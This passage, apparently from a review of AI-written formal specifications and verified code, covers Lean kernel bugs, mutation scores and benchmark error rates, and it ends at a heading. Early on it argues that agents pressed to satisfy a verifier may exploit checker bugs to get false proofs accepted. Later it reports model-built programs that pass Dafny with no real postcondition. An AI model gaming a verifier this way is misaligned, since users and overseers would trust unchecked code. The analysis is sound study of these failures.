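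Lean had two such bugs in July 2026, both in the kernel that checks its proofs. Each allowed a malicious program running alongside the proof to get any statement accepted, including a false one. According to the Lean (2026) release notes of 22 July, Patrick Hulin discovered the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The second came to light when Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance, produced a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in arithmetic. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes Lean's developers as saying that they released a fix within an hour of the bug report.

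Checking the proof with a second, independent program helps, but it can still fail. The Lean notes of 28 July explain that the external checker nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug. But it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

Other parts of the toolchain have had similar faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct because of a flaw outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a fault in an SMT solver that could invalidate proofs about cryptographic programs.

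The argument that nobody would trigger such a bug by accident is weaker when a model writes the code. An agent under pressure to satisfy a verifier may try things that an honest programmer wouldn't, and Lean's July bugs were the kind it could exploit to get an invalid proof accepted.

### A verified program written by agents

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. Two functions that left the data unchanged would satisfy this theorem too, but lean-zip also includes proofs about the compression method.

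In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, reported an attempt to break it. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified, and had the agent test it with more than 105 million deliberately awkward inputs. The agent found two bugs:

- The part that reads ZIP archives had no proofs. It believed whatever file size the archive stated, so a 156-byte file claiming to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.
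- Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program, calculated how much memory to reserve by adding 24 bytes to the requested size. For a size close to the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to about 23 bytes. The program could then write far more data than fitted in that space.

The second bug was an integer overflow, like the old bug in Java's binary search, but it was in code that the proofs depended on and did not cover. It affected every version of Lean at the time, and the Lean notes of 14 April confirm the fix.

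The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but this is limited evidence for the proofs because Lean's design prevents most memory errors even in unverified programs. The tests mainly checked for crashes and unsafe memory use, so they were less suited to finding wrong answers.

### How much the proved parts can be trusted

Defenders of verification reply that in each case, the bugs clustered outside the proved parts. The lean-zip post concludes that verification works where people apply it, and Fonseca and colleagues think verification made the components it covered more reliable.

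The pattern is partly true by definition. If the specification and the verifier are right, verified code can't violate a property that someone has proved about it, so any remaining bug has to involve something else. Verification also removed bugs from places where they are otherwise common, which is more informative. Fonseca and colleagues read a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing bug counts directly, because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users. But CompCert's results support the same conclusion, and that comparison used the same kind of random tests on the other compilers.

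Bug counts probably understate specification errors. Fonseca and colleagues found two such errors, neither of which caused a crash or a wrong result, and the same seems to be true of CompCert's register errors. Testing only the finished program will miss a specification that is too weak if the code happens to be right.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the reliability of verified parts to redundancy. A verified part can violate the intended property only if the code has a mistake and the specification or verifier has another that hides it. If people write the specification and the code with separate care, two matching mistakes are unlikely.

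A model that writes both the program and its specification from the same English request can easily make the same mistake in both. If it overlooks the word "leftmost", it may write a search that returns before finding the leftmost match, along with a postcondition that allows any match. The proof will succeed, although a single test on an array with repeated elements could expose the mistake.

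## Can tests and specifications be measured on one scale?

Tests and specifications can be measured on one scale, up to a point. A researcher can check a test suite and a specification against the same mutants, which are copies of a program with planted errors. The one with the lower mutation score, meaning the share of mutants it catches, is weaker. But the scores depend heavily on which errors the researcher plants, and they can't show that a specification is too strong.

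### The score and a worked example

The score is a simple fraction:

mutation score = mutants rejected / (all mutants − mutants that change nothing)

A mutant that behaves exactly like the original isn't an error, so it shouldn't count.

There are two kinds of mutant. An output mutant keeps the input and replaces the correct output with a wrong one. A program mutant changes the code. A test suite rejects a program mutant if at least one test fails, and a specification rejects it if the changed program can give a forbidden output for some valid input.

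When `Leftmost` is given the array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and k = 20, the correct answer is 1, and the output mutants are the five wrong answers from -1 to 4. A postcondition without the "no earlier match" line rejects -1, 0 and 4 but accepts 2 and 3, so it scores 60%. With that line, it rejects all five and scores 100%.

Output mutants are a poor way to grade tests, though. The test `Leftmost([10, 20, 20, 20, 30], 20) == 1` also rejects all five wrong answers, as any test with an exact expected output does on its own input. Program mutants give a fairer comparison, because one faulty program can go wrong on many inputs or on few:

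| Program mutant | Test on [10, 20, 30], k = 20 | Test on [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 20 | Postcondition requiring only a match | Full postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the last match | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Stops at any match | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Uses `a[mid] <= k` | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Never looks at position 0 | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
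| **Score** | **25%** | **75%** | **50%** | **100%** |

The "last match" program passes the test without repeated elements, because the first and last match are the same. The better test scores higher than the weak postcondition, but this depends on the list of mutants. Adding a program that returns 0 when k is absent would bring both scores to 60%, since neither test covers an absent k.

### Mutants written by a model

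In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) scored postconditions on program mutants. They asked three models to turn the descriptions of the 164 HumanEval tasks into Python assertions. To get the mutants, they had GPT-3.5 attempt each task 200 times and kept the attempts that failed the benchmark's extended tests. They then asked it for 200 more programs with deliberate mistakes. For each task, they kept one mutant for each distinct set of failed tests, which left a median of 55 per task.

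If C is the set of mutants and T the set of test inputs, a postcondition's score is

|{c ∈ C : the postcondition is false for (i, c(i)) on some i ∈ T}| / |C|

where c(i) is the output of mutant c on input i. This version has no mutants that change nothing, since every program in C fails at least one test. For the same reason, the full test suite would score 100% automatically. The set can rank postconditions against each other, but it can't show whether they are better than those tests.

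When the prompt asked GPT-4 to capture the whole task, 63% of its postconditions were consistent with the correct program, and these rejected 85% of the mutants on average. When the prompt asked for a simple property instead, 77% were consistent, but they rejected only 52%. The rejection rate also varied with what the assertions checked. Those that included a type check on the result rejected 27% of mutants on average, while those that equated part of the result with another expression rejected 89%.

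### Scoring a specification without a program

Endres and colleagues could run their assertions. Many Dafny specifications can't run, because they say "for all" over unlimited ranges. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, has the verifier judge output mutants instead:

1. Take a test's input and expected output.
2. Replace the method's body with code that assumes that input and returns that output.
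3. Ask Dafny to prove the postcondition. It should succeed.
4. Change the output and ask again. Now it should fail.

The score is the share of changed outputs, up to five per test, for which the proof fails. Calculating it requires correct tests but not a correct program.

Lahiri tried this on 153 Dafny specifications that people had labelled as strong, weak or wrong, and the tool could handle 64 of them. With a few exceptions, the specifications labelled strong scored above 0.66 and the weak ones scored below it.

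One exception was a task to find the elements that two arrays share. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10] the answer is [4, 5]. GPT-4 had written a postcondition with two parts, which the reviewers labelled strong. One part forbids repeated elements in the result. The other amounts to this:

```dafny
ensures forall v :: v in result ==> v in a[..] && v in b[..]
```

The specification requires every element of the result to be in both arrays, but it doesn't require the result to include every element they share. An empty list therefore satisfies it for any two arrays. Dafny accepted [4] and [5] as answers, and the specification scored 0.6. Changing `==>` to `<==>` fixes the problem.

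A failed proof can also mean that the solver could not finish. To confirm that 97 is prime, for example, it may have to consider every smaller number. Lahiri counts a failure as a rejection because Dafny has just proved the same condition for the correct output, so the reasoning should be nearly identical. That is a reasonable guess, but the score is too high wherever the guess is wrong.

### "Sound" and "complete"

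Scores for the two faults go by several names, and "sound" and "complete" swap places between papers:

| Source | Word for "not too weak" | Word for "not too strong" |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | sound | complete |
| Lahiri | complete | sound, or correct |
| Endres and colleagues | bug-complete | correct |

Both conventions make sense. Agarwal and colleagues treat a specification as a filter on behaviour, which is sound if it accepts no incorrect behaviour. Lahiri treats it as a claim about correct programs, which is sound if it holds for all of them. The postcondition that accepts any match is therefore unsound for Agarwal and colleagues, but sound and incomplete for Lahiri. A postcondition that forbids -1 is sound and incomplete for Agarwal and colleagues, but unsound for Lahiri.

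### Mutants that change nothing

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) mutates the code of verified Dafny programs and reruns the verifier with the specifications unchanged. It uses 40 kinds of small edit, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or deleting a statement, ten of which come from bug fixes in public Dafny projects. It produced 118,458 mutants from 794 programs, and the verifier rejected an average of 82% per program. This score excludes mutants that don't compile or on which the verifier times out.

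The more useful result is what the surviving mutants turned out to be. Amaral and colleagues inspected 284 of them, all in methods with postconditions, which took one person eight hours:

| What the surviving mutant was | Number |
|---|---|
| Equivalent to the original program | 157 |
| Evidence of a weak specification | 77 |
| Unclear | 50 |

More than half of the apparent misses were therefore not real misses. The 77 useful mutants came from five weak specifications. One, for inserting a value into a search tree, did not require the value to be in the tree afterwards. Another was the shared-elements specification that Lahiri had caught.

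Whether a mutant is equivalent can depend on the language's integer arithmetic. In `Leftmost`, replacing `lo + (hi - lo) / 2` with `(lo + hi) / 2` doesn't change the result in Dafny, where integers have no upper limit. In Java, the same edit introduces the overflow bug that went unnoticed for nine years.

The verifier can also reject a mutant that behaves correctly. Suppose `hi` starts at `a.Length - 1` instead of `a.Length`. The search still returns the right answer for every sorted array, because the final check covers the last element. But the invariant requires every element from `hi` onwards to be at least k, which is false at the start if the last element is smaller than k, so verification fails. The rejection is credited to the contract, although the outdated invariant caused it.

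This could give a weak contract a very high score. If `Leftmost` lost its "no earlier match" line, small edits to the code would still tend to break its invariants or leave its answers unchanged. Only a different algorithm, with its own invariants, would show that the contract now allows returning the last match.

### Proving that only one answer is possible

Two groups have tried to replace the fraction with a proof. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) awards an equivalence score if the code and the specification each imply the other. Ordinary verification shows that the code satisfies the specification. For the reverse direction, the tool tries to prove in Dafny that any output satisfying the postcondition equals the method's actual output. One example is a `Max` method whose only postcondition is that the result is at least `a`. With `a = 1` and `b = 2`, the postcondition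 allows 1 or 50, but the method returns 2, so the proof fails.

By this standard, many published specifications are loose. The share that passed was 76% in DafnySynthesis (the source of the specifications Lahiri tested), 61% in CloverBench and 43% in DafnyBench, which wasn't designed to have complete specifications.

A failed proof doesn't establish that a specification is weak, however, so these percentages are lower bounds. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, found that the check recognised only 453 of 587 specifications that do allow exactly one output. Their own tool looks for evidence on both sides:

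- To certify a specification as strong, it calls the method twice on the same input and asks Dafny to prove that the outputs are equal. Dafny knows nothing about each call except the contract, so a proof means that the contract allows only one answer.
- To certify a specification as weak, it looks for a second program that also verifies, and an input on which the two programs differ. For `Leftmost` without its last `ensures` line, a last-match search and the array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] would do, since the answers for k = 20 are 1 and 3.

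In one real case, a program had to compute how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The specification was labelled strong in the benchmark, but it required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 passed verification. By contrast, the original program returned 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

The tool certified 91.3% of 3,910 methods automatically. Silva and colleagues wrote four of the remaining certificates by hand, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 completed the other 336 at about $0.27 each. A separate program and Dafny check every certificate, so nobody has to trust the agent.

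With a certificate for every method, Silva and colleagues could test the mutation score itself. They looked at 324 methods that had a score but no automatic certificate, and predicted "strong" only if the specification rejected every mutant:

| | Scored 100% | Scored below 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Strong specifications | 11 | 61 |
| Weak specifications | 21 | 231 |

Specifications with a perfect score were more often weak than strong. The correlation between predicted and actual strength was 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Equivalent mutants, which are edits that don't change what a program does, lowered the scores of most of the strong specifications. The 21 weak ones got perfect scores because no small edit produced a program that still verified.

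These were the difficult methods left over after both automatic searches had failed, so the score probably does better on ordinary ones. A threshold of 83% would also have raised the correlation to 0.70, but Silva and colleagues could find that threshold only by looking at the answers. It seems fair to use the mutation score as a warning that a specification may be loose, but unwise to treat 100% as a guarantee.

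### One answer is not always the goal

In this work, "strong" means that exactly one output is possible, which isn't the same as matching the intent. A contract for ordering tasks should allow every valid order, but both proof methods would give it a lower score for doing so. In an appendix to the preprint of the 2024 paper, Lahiri rejects a similar test because [4, 5] and [5, 4] are both acceptable lists of shared elements.

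A specification can also require the wrong output. Silva and colleagues found one that human reviewers had labelled weak even though it allowed exactly one output. The reviewers were right to mark it down, because that output wasn't what the task description asked for.

The equivalence score has the same weakness because it compares the specification with the code, and a model can write both to match each other. GPT-5, the best of the three models that Zeng and colleagues tested in full, produced equivalent code and specifications for only 2.65% of new problems. Many of those solutions were for a simplified version of the problem.

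### Real bugs

Mutants are useful only if they resemble the mistakes that people and models make. Endres and colleagues argue that small edits to a correct program don't resemble real mistakes, which may involve a different loop or library call throughout. Their results support some caution about planted errors. GPT-4's fullest postconditions rejected 85% of all mutants but 81% of those that GPT-3.5 had written while trying to be correct. The simple postconditions rejected 52% and 40%, respectively.

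Lahiri likewise argues that output mutants should reflect natural errors. Randomly adding 7 to a number, for example, only crudely imitates an off-by-one mistake. Agarwal and colleagues avoid the problem by testing specifications on cases that programming contestants wrote to break each other's solutions.

Endres and colleagues also tried their method on 525 real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of historical faults in Java projects. They counted a bug as caught if a postcondition held for the repaired code on all the project's tests and failed on the buggy code. Postconditions caught 64 bugs, about one in eight. That total combines results from two models and two prompts. The best single combination, GPT-4 with the buggy code in its prompt, caught 47.

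One of these bugs was in a function that wraps text to a given width. Its documentation stated the maximum number of characters per line, and GPT-4 turned that into an assertion that no line is longer. The buggy version sometimes indented lines past the limit.

This experiment also comes close to a direct comparison between specifications and tests. TOGA, a neural tool, predicts the expected result of a test whose inputs another program has generated. On the same bugs, the results barely overlapped:

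| Caught by | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Postconditions only | 59 |
| TOGA's tests only | 37 |
| Both | 5 |

Postconditions caught 64 bugs and TOGA caught 42, but the comparison was uneven. The postconditions ran on the projects' own tests, including those known to trigger each bug, while TOGA depended on generated inputs. For 52 of the 64 bugs, none of the generated inputs reached the faulty code. The difference in bugs caught therefore reflects the inputs more than how well each form of expected result detects a wrong answer. A postcondition also needs a source of inputs, unless a verifier can prove it.

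The small overlap is better evidence. Most of the bugs that TOGA caught involved an exception that the code should or shouldn't have raised, while the postconditions described only normal results. The two approaches missed different bugs, which a single score for each wouldn't show.

### Full marks for rejecting everything

The postcondition `ensures false` rejects every mutant and so scores 100%. It also rejects every correct program. A mutation score therefore means little unless the specification has first accepted correct behaviour, and it takes two rates to describe how well a specification or test suite fits the intent:

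- right outputs accepted / right outputs tried
- wrong outputs rejected / wrong outputs tried

Endres et al. and Lahiri check both whether a specification accepts correct behavior and whether it rejects incorrect behavior. MutDafny starts from programs that already verify, which rules out `ensures false` on any valid input but not contracts that are too strict in subtler ways. If a contract for ordering tasks requires alphabetical order wherever the dependencies allow it, and the original program happens to produce that order, the contract will reject mutants that return other valid orders, and each rejection will raise its score.

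An overly strict precondition can also raise the score. If the precondition of `Leftmost` requires a strictly increasing array, the "last match" program gives the right answer on every input still allowed. It then counts as a mutant that changes nothing and is excluded from the fraction. The "any match" program is excluded for the same reason, so the contract whose postcondition requires only a match scores 100% on the four mutants in the table above.

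All of this assumes that the original program or test is right. Three tests in Lahiri's study were wrong because of copying errors, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25. When Zeng and colleagues ran 648 of their translated Dafny programs on the original unit tests, 18% failed at least one. A correct specification of the task would fail the equivalence check against such a program, while one that reproduces the bug could pass.

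## How often are specifications written by models wrong?

In most studies from 2026, even the best model got between a fifth and a half of its specifications wrong. Those studies mainly used short, carefully described programming problems, which leave less open to interpretation than most requests at work. The rates depend heavily on what each study counted as wrong.

### Contest problems and attempts to break them

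In May 2026, Agarwal and colleagues released Verus-SpecBench, a set of 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. An agent reads each problem and writes a precondition and a postcondition in Verus, but no program. In one problem, the input is a list of stick lengths, and the output must be four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area. The description guarantees that at least one rectangle exists.

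A specification passes only if it gets every case right in four groups:

| Group | The specification should | Example | Median cases per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid inputs | accept | Sticks 2, 8, 1, 4, 8, 2, 1, 5 | 97 |
| Invalid inputs | reject | Sticks 5, 2, 1, 3, 4, which form no rectangle | 12 |
| Correct outputs | accept | 2, 2, 1, 1 for the first list (36 / 2 = 18) | 93 |
| Wrong outputs | reject | 2, 2, 8, 8 for the first list (400 / 16 = 25) | 29 |

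Most of the cases to reject come from "hacks". After a contestant's program passes the official tests, a rival can submit an input that might break it. If Codeforces finds that the input violates the problem's rules, the input goes into the second group. If the input is valid and the program gets it wrong, the input and the wrong answer go into the fourth group.

Agarwal and colleagues grade a case by first using Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects it. If Verus can't prove either, they translate the specification into ordinary Rust, replacing "for all" with loops, and run it.

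| Model | Right on all cases to accept | Right on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Three open models | 24.8% to 31.8% | 21.5% to 25.5% |

Adding cases that a specification should reject lowered GPT-5.3 Codex's score by 19 points. The agents could test their specifications on three sample cases as they worked, but a specification should accept all three, so the samples couldn't reveal whether a specification was too weak. Many of the open models' failures were simple syntax errors.

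Models can often solve a problem that they can't specify. Agarwal and colleagues had Python code from GPT-5.3 Codex for 187 problems that the model failed to specify and that had one correct output per input. The code was right for 153 of them (82%).

The scores count each wrong specification as one failure, even though the errors differ greatly in seriousness. If a specification for the sticks problem omits the guarantee that a rectangle exists, no program can satisfy it, so the verifier will reject every program. If the specification accepts 2, 2, 8, 8, a wrong program can pass verification. The true failure rates may also be higher than the measured ones, because a specification can pass every test case and still be wrong on some other input.

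### Newer models and other languages

In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked models to write Lean specifications for 300 problems from the practice site LeetCode. Each specification needed two versions of the postcondition, one in pure logic and one that Lean could run on test cases. A specification counted as right if it compiled, passed the tests and satisfied several judge models.

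| Model | Right on first attempt | Right at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.7% | 81.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 43.8% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.8% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4.5% | 14.3% |
| The same Qwen model after training for this task | 65.7% | 84.3% |

These models are newer than those tested on Verus-SpecBench but don't score higher, probably because the double postcondition makes the task harder. VERINA is a better sign of progress. The best general-purpose model in May 2025 wrote correct specifications for 52.3% of its tasks, and Claude Opus 5 reached 77.8%.

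On VERINA, adding example tests to the prompt raised Claude Opus 5's first-attempt score to 86.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 42.1% to 85.1%. The prompts seem to have contained the same cases used to grade the answers, so part of the gain may come from fitting those cases. Even so, the result suggests that a person who wants a formal specification should give the model examples as well as a description.

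Some specifications that pass both the tests and the judges are still wrong. Two of the researchers read 100 accepted specifications from the trained models and found ten faulty ones, all with mistakes in the precondition. A review of the 300 reference problems, which had passed the same checks, found errors in 21.

Real bug reports are harder to specify than practice problems. On SWE-bench, Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write its own specification for each bug fix, and only 56% of these specifications passed an audit by other models. Those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour.

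Ma and colleagues report that 92% of specifications failed the audit when the agent didn't resolve the issue, compared with 51% when it did. Since the agent resolved about 85% of issues, those rates would mean that only 43% of specifications passed overall, so they presumably cover a different set from the 56% figure.

### Specifications for code that may be wrong

People may also want a specification to check code they already have. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this use in October on 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. Three models received each program and its English requirement, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a contract in ACSL, a specification language for C. The verifier Frama-C then checked the program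 against the contract.

A faithful contract for a wrong program must fail verification, because the program doesn't do what the contract requires. If a wrong program passes, something is wrong with the contract. But failure doesn't prove that the contract is faithful, since the solver may have given up or the contract may be wrong in some other way. Wang, Chen and colleagues therefore also ran each program on up to 40 test cases with the contract switched on as a runtime check. They sorted the contracts into four main classes:

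| Class | Verification | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | fails | The contract matches the requirement and exposes the bug |
| Wrong | fails | The contract doesn't match the requirement, and the program fails it anyway |
| Weak | passes | The contract is too loose to exclude the bug |
| Misled | passes | The contract describes what the faulty code does |

For the 903 wrong programs, the results were:

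| Model | Correct | Wrong | Weak | Misled | Unclear | Invalid syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 235 (26.0%) | 156 | 6 | 27 | 303 | 176 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 222 (24.6%) | 103 | 35 | 48 | 82 | 413 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 219 (24.3%) | 109 | 33 | 36 | 116 | 390 |

The share of correct contracts is a rough estimate. It may be too low for GPT-5.5, which often wrote contracts too complex for the automatic method to classify. In a sample of 50, human reviewers judged 15 of its contracts correct, while the automatic method found seven. But the rule for "correct" is generous. A contract qualifies if it fails verification and stops more than 40% of the runs that give wrong answers. The rule doesn't check whether the contract accepts right answers, so `ensures false` would qualify.

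The split between weak and misled is also doubtful. If a program has passed verification, a runtime check of the same contract should fail only when a test input violates the precondition (or the verifier missed something, such as an overflow). A postcondition that copies the bug would let every run finish, so the automatic method would classify it as weak. The total for the two classes is more reliable because it is the number of wrong programs that passed verification.

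That total is small but important, because these are the cases in which someone would trust a wrong program. With GPT-5.5's contracts, 33 wrong programs and 126 of the 500 correct ones passed verification, so about one in five verified programs was wrong. With GPT-5.4 mini's contracts, 83 wrong programs and 73 correct ones passed, so in this collection a verified program was more likely to be wrong than right.

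A model can also get a higher verification rate by ignoring the requirement. On the correct programs, GPT-5.5's contracts verified 36.6% of the time when it saw only the code, and 25.2% when it also saw the requirement. In one task, the requirement defined a shape step by step, each version adding cells to the previous one. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied the code's formula into the postcondition, and the contract verified immediately. When it also saw the requirement, it wrote a contract with the same step-by-step definition. That contract may well have been more faithful to the requirement, but the solver couldn't connect its definition to the formula in the code.

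Repeated repair helped the other two models more than it helped GPT-5.5, whose share of correct contracts peaked after one round and then fell. All three models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so these rates probably understate what they could do with it on.

### Verified programs with no postcondition

A model can also get code through a verifier without specifying its output at all. Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025), in *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation*, built a chatbot that writes Python by way of Dafny, which the user never sees:

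1. The model turns the request into Dafny and describes the result to the user in English.
2. The user corrects the description until it matches what they want.
3. The model writes the code and proof, and tries again until Dafny accepts them.
4. Dafny generates extra tests and translates the program into Python.

In a demonstration, the user wanted a sequence that starts 0, 0, 1 and in which each later number is the sum of the previous three. The user typed n-4 instead of n-3, so the number at position 3 depended on one at position -1. The model apparently fixed this by adding a fourth starting value, and Dafny accepted the result. The English summary mentioned the extra value, which gave the user a chance to correct the typo.

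The prototype, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced a program for 144 of the 164 HumanEval tasks, and 127 of these programs passed every test. That is 77% of all tasks, compared with 86% when the same model wrote Python directly.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt this system with Claude Opus 4.7 and looked at what Dafny had actually proved. They checked whether each program had any postcondition, and whether a postcondition referred to a function or predicate in a separate specification file:

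| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny accepts the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | about 11% |
| Accepted programs with a separately defined specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The likely cause is the prompt. Its example of good output is a method with no postcondition, followed by the user's tests as `expect` statements. Dafny assumes these statements are true when it verifies a program and checks them only when the program runs. If Dafny accepts a program, that therefore guarantees almost nothing about the program's answers. Most of the answers were still right, since 92.6% of attempts on HumanEval passed the basic tests.

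The 1.9% figure is easy to misread as the share of programs with a meaningful specification. Vempaty and colleagues warn that a missing reference doesn't prove that a specification is empty. This contract is complete, but fails their check because it doesn't refer to a separate definition:

```dafny
method Double(x: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r == 2 * x
```

This one passes the check and requires nothing:

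```dafny
predicate DoubleCorrect(x: int, r: int) { true }

method Double(x: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures DoubleCorrect(x, r)
```

The more telling number is the 94.7% of accepted HumanEval programs with no postcondition at all.

Programs with a postcondition passed the tests less often than those without one. The rates were 80.2% versus 94.2% on HumanEval, 59.6% versus 66.1% on LeetCodeDataset, and 53.2% versus 62.6% on LiveCodeBench. The model chose when to write postconditions and may have done so more often on harder problems, so the gap doesn't show that writing them harms the code. The HumanEval comparison also includes only 86 programs with a postcondition.

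### Verified programs with a postcondition

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG, which rejects any component without a reference to a separate specification. They used it to write Rust programs and ran the fully verified ones on hidden tests. Of these, 124 of 1,080 (11.48%) failed on a set of short tasks, and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed on the LeetCode problems in VeriContest.

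Weak specifications probably explain some of these failures, but the translation from Dafny to Rust, the test setup or slow code could explain others. When verified programs from *AxDafny* failed their contest tests, every failure was due to time or memory.

VeriContest's Post2Exe check tests the specification more directly by running the postcondition on correct and wrong outputs. Vempaty and colleagues examined 1,316 VeriContest programs that had verified and passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) also passed Post2Exe and a check that the precondition was equivalent to the reference. The rest had valid proofs and apparently correct code, but their specifications failed at least one of the two checks.

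### Contracts for code that manages memory

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower error rates. VeriFast verifies C programs that manage their own memory, and its contracts state which parts of memory a function may use. Three older models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o) wrote specifications for 303 functions. For each function, they started from an English description, a formal contract, or a fuller formal contract. Reviewers then compared the meaning of the models' contracts with that of the original.

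| Starting point | Equivalent | Stronger | Weaker | Otherwise changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71% | 11% | 13% | 5% |
| Formal contract | 94% | 3% | 0.2% | 3% |
| Fuller formal contract | 95% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

Of the 2,727 outputs, 87% were equivalent, but two thirds of all the outputs started from a formal contract, so the models mostly had to keep what was already there. The English row is the relevant one for someone who starts with a request. Fan and colleagues report 83% for English because they count stronger contracts as preserving the behaviour, although some of those contracts may be too strong.

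Even 71% is high for models of that age, and the English descriptions help explain it because they are already close to formal contracts. One states that the function requires the head of an acyclic list and returns the head of an acyclic list. Most of the difficulty was in the proofs. Only 31.4% of the outputs verified, and 94% of the errors in a sample of failures came from poor knowledge of VeriFast and its memory rules.

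The reviewers initially disagreed about more than 275 of the 909 contracts written from English, because the descriptions were ambiguous. If experts can't agree on whether a contract matches a request, no study can measure the error rate very precisely.

### Models as judges

Several of these studies used models to judge specifications, which is cheaper than paying experts, but the models make mistakes in judging too. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to assess 527 of its own specifications that compiled. It approved 49 (26%) of the 191 wrong ones and rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed every test. Keeping only the specifications it approved would have cut the share of wrong ones from 36% to 14%.

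Results are similar in mathematics, where the statements are theorems instead of program specifications. In *ProofPatch* (2026), a model judged with 84.5% accuracy whether Lean statements matched their English originals. On graduate-level mathematics, only 40 of the 78 statements it flagged as unfaithful actually were. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) used a stricter rule that required both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score a statement at least 9 out of 10. People confirmed 67 of 70 statements accepted this way. Gemini may have added little as a second judge, because it accepted almost everything that GPT-5.2 did.

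A model can also judge the code without a formal specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues tried this with HoarePrompt, which has the model describe the program's state in English at each step and then decide whether the program meets the requirement. On a smaller sample, GPT-5.5 approved 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the wrong ones. When the same model wrote contracts for the full set, 25.2% of the correct programs and 3.7% of the wrong ones verified.

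The contracts judged programs much less accurately than HoarePrompt, and the published comparison widens the gap by the way it counts mistakes. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on right and wrong programs, for which guessing scores 0.5. HoarePrompt scored 0.91 and the contracts 0.26. However, the contracts' score counts a wrong program as a mistake unless its contract fell in the "correct" class, even if the verifier rejected the program. Judged only by whether the program verified, the contracts score about 0.61, which is still well below HoarePrompt, mainly because so many correct programs failed to verify.

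### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The headline figures describe different events:

| Study | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 22% to 49% | Specifications by three leading models that fail at least one test case or don't compile |
| Wang, Yuan and colleagues | 42% | First attempts by Claude Opus 5 that fail the tests or the judges |
| Ma and colleagues | 44% | Specifications for real bug fixes that fail an audit by models |
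| Wang, Chen and colleagues | 74% to 76% | Contracts for wrong programs that don't clearly expose the bug |
| Vempaty and colleagues | 11% to 15% | Verified programs that fail hidden tests |
| Fan and colleagues | 17% | Contracts from English that are weaker or otherwise changed |

The first three rates are for specifications, while Vempaty and colleagues' rate is for programs that had already passed a verifier. Some studies count syntax errors as failures, although such errors can't mislead anyone. The models range from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5, and no scores appear to have been published for the models that proved nearly all of VeriContest in October.

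The choice of denominator can change a result severalfold. The 229 VeriContest programs that verified but failed their tests are 14.8% of the verified programs but 3.3% of VCG's 6,870 attempts. Someone deciding whether to trust a verified program needs the first figure, while the second is useful for comparing how often two systems produce programs that verify but fail their tests.

The first kind of figure also depends on how many of the programs were wrong to begin with. About one in five of the programs that verified against GPT-5.5's contracts was wrong, but 64% of all the programs in that study were wrong. If only 5% had been wrong and the contracts had worked equally well, fewer than one in a hundred verified programs would have been wrong.

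## How can people check that a specification says what they meant?

Only the person who asked for the code can say whether a specification matches what they meant. A verifier compares code with a specification, and other tools compare specifications with tests, English descriptions or each other, but all of these can be consistent with each other and still describe something the person didn't want, so no program can certify that a specification matches the person's intent. Several checks that take little effort can show that it doesn't, and most of them produce a concrete input and output for the person to judge, which helps because people who only read the logic miss many mistakes.

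### Five checks

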